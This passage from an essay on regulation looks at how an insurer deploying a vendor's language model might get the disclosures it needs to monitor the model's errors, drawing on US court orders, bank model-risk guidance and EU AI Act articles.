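An order for source code would be less useful with a language model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights, and the program that runs them can be short. Experts would need to run the model and record its activations, perhaps inside a secure enclave. The insurer couldn't rely on these cases against her vendor, because due process restrains the state and not private companies. If she sued the vendor in an American court for misstating the model's accuracy, the judge could order disclosure under a similar protective order, but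 by then she would already have paid for its mistakes.

### Bank supervisors and vendor models

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance telling banks to validate vendors' models as well as their own. If a vendor withheld the code, banks were to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output) and on comparison with other models.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that a bank might not receive a vendor's "underlying code, data, or methodology" but that the same principles apply. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, and should keep comparing its outputs with what happened. The insurer's clerks make this comparison every week when they check a thousand labels.

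The new text is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover a bank's use of GPT-6.2 to read letters. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of such AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools still fall under the general expectations for managing risk.

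Other guidance has started to fill the gap. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", which covers everyday uses such as credit decisions and customer service. The framework includes vendor risk, testing and performance monitoring. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI. Supervisors address such documents to banks, so a bank gains no legal right to a vendor's logprobs. But the bank can use them in bargaining, by telling the vendor that examiners will ask how the bank tested the model.

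### What a deployer could use

The Commission's powers, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling and the American cases would do little to help the insurer build a monitor. The Commission can use Article 92 before anyone is harmed, but it must keep its findings confidential. The court rulings mostly help people who are already contesting a decision, and material disclosed under a protective order stays within the case.

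The documents required by Articles 13 and 53 could help the engineer indirectly, by showing where to look for errors. If a vendor disclosed that its model tends to name the last cause mentioned in a text, she might think of checking letters that mention firefighters. If these make up 2 per cent of the post, or 200 letters a week, and the model gets half of them wrong, sending them all to the clerks would catch 100 errors and leave 800 checks for everything else. Repeated sampling could miss all 100 if the model always made the same mistake.

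Only Article 25 might require a vendor to supply a signal for each output. It will not apply before December 2027, and then only to high-risk systems whose makers can show they need the signal to comply. The insurer will still have to negotiate for a signal for her claim letters.
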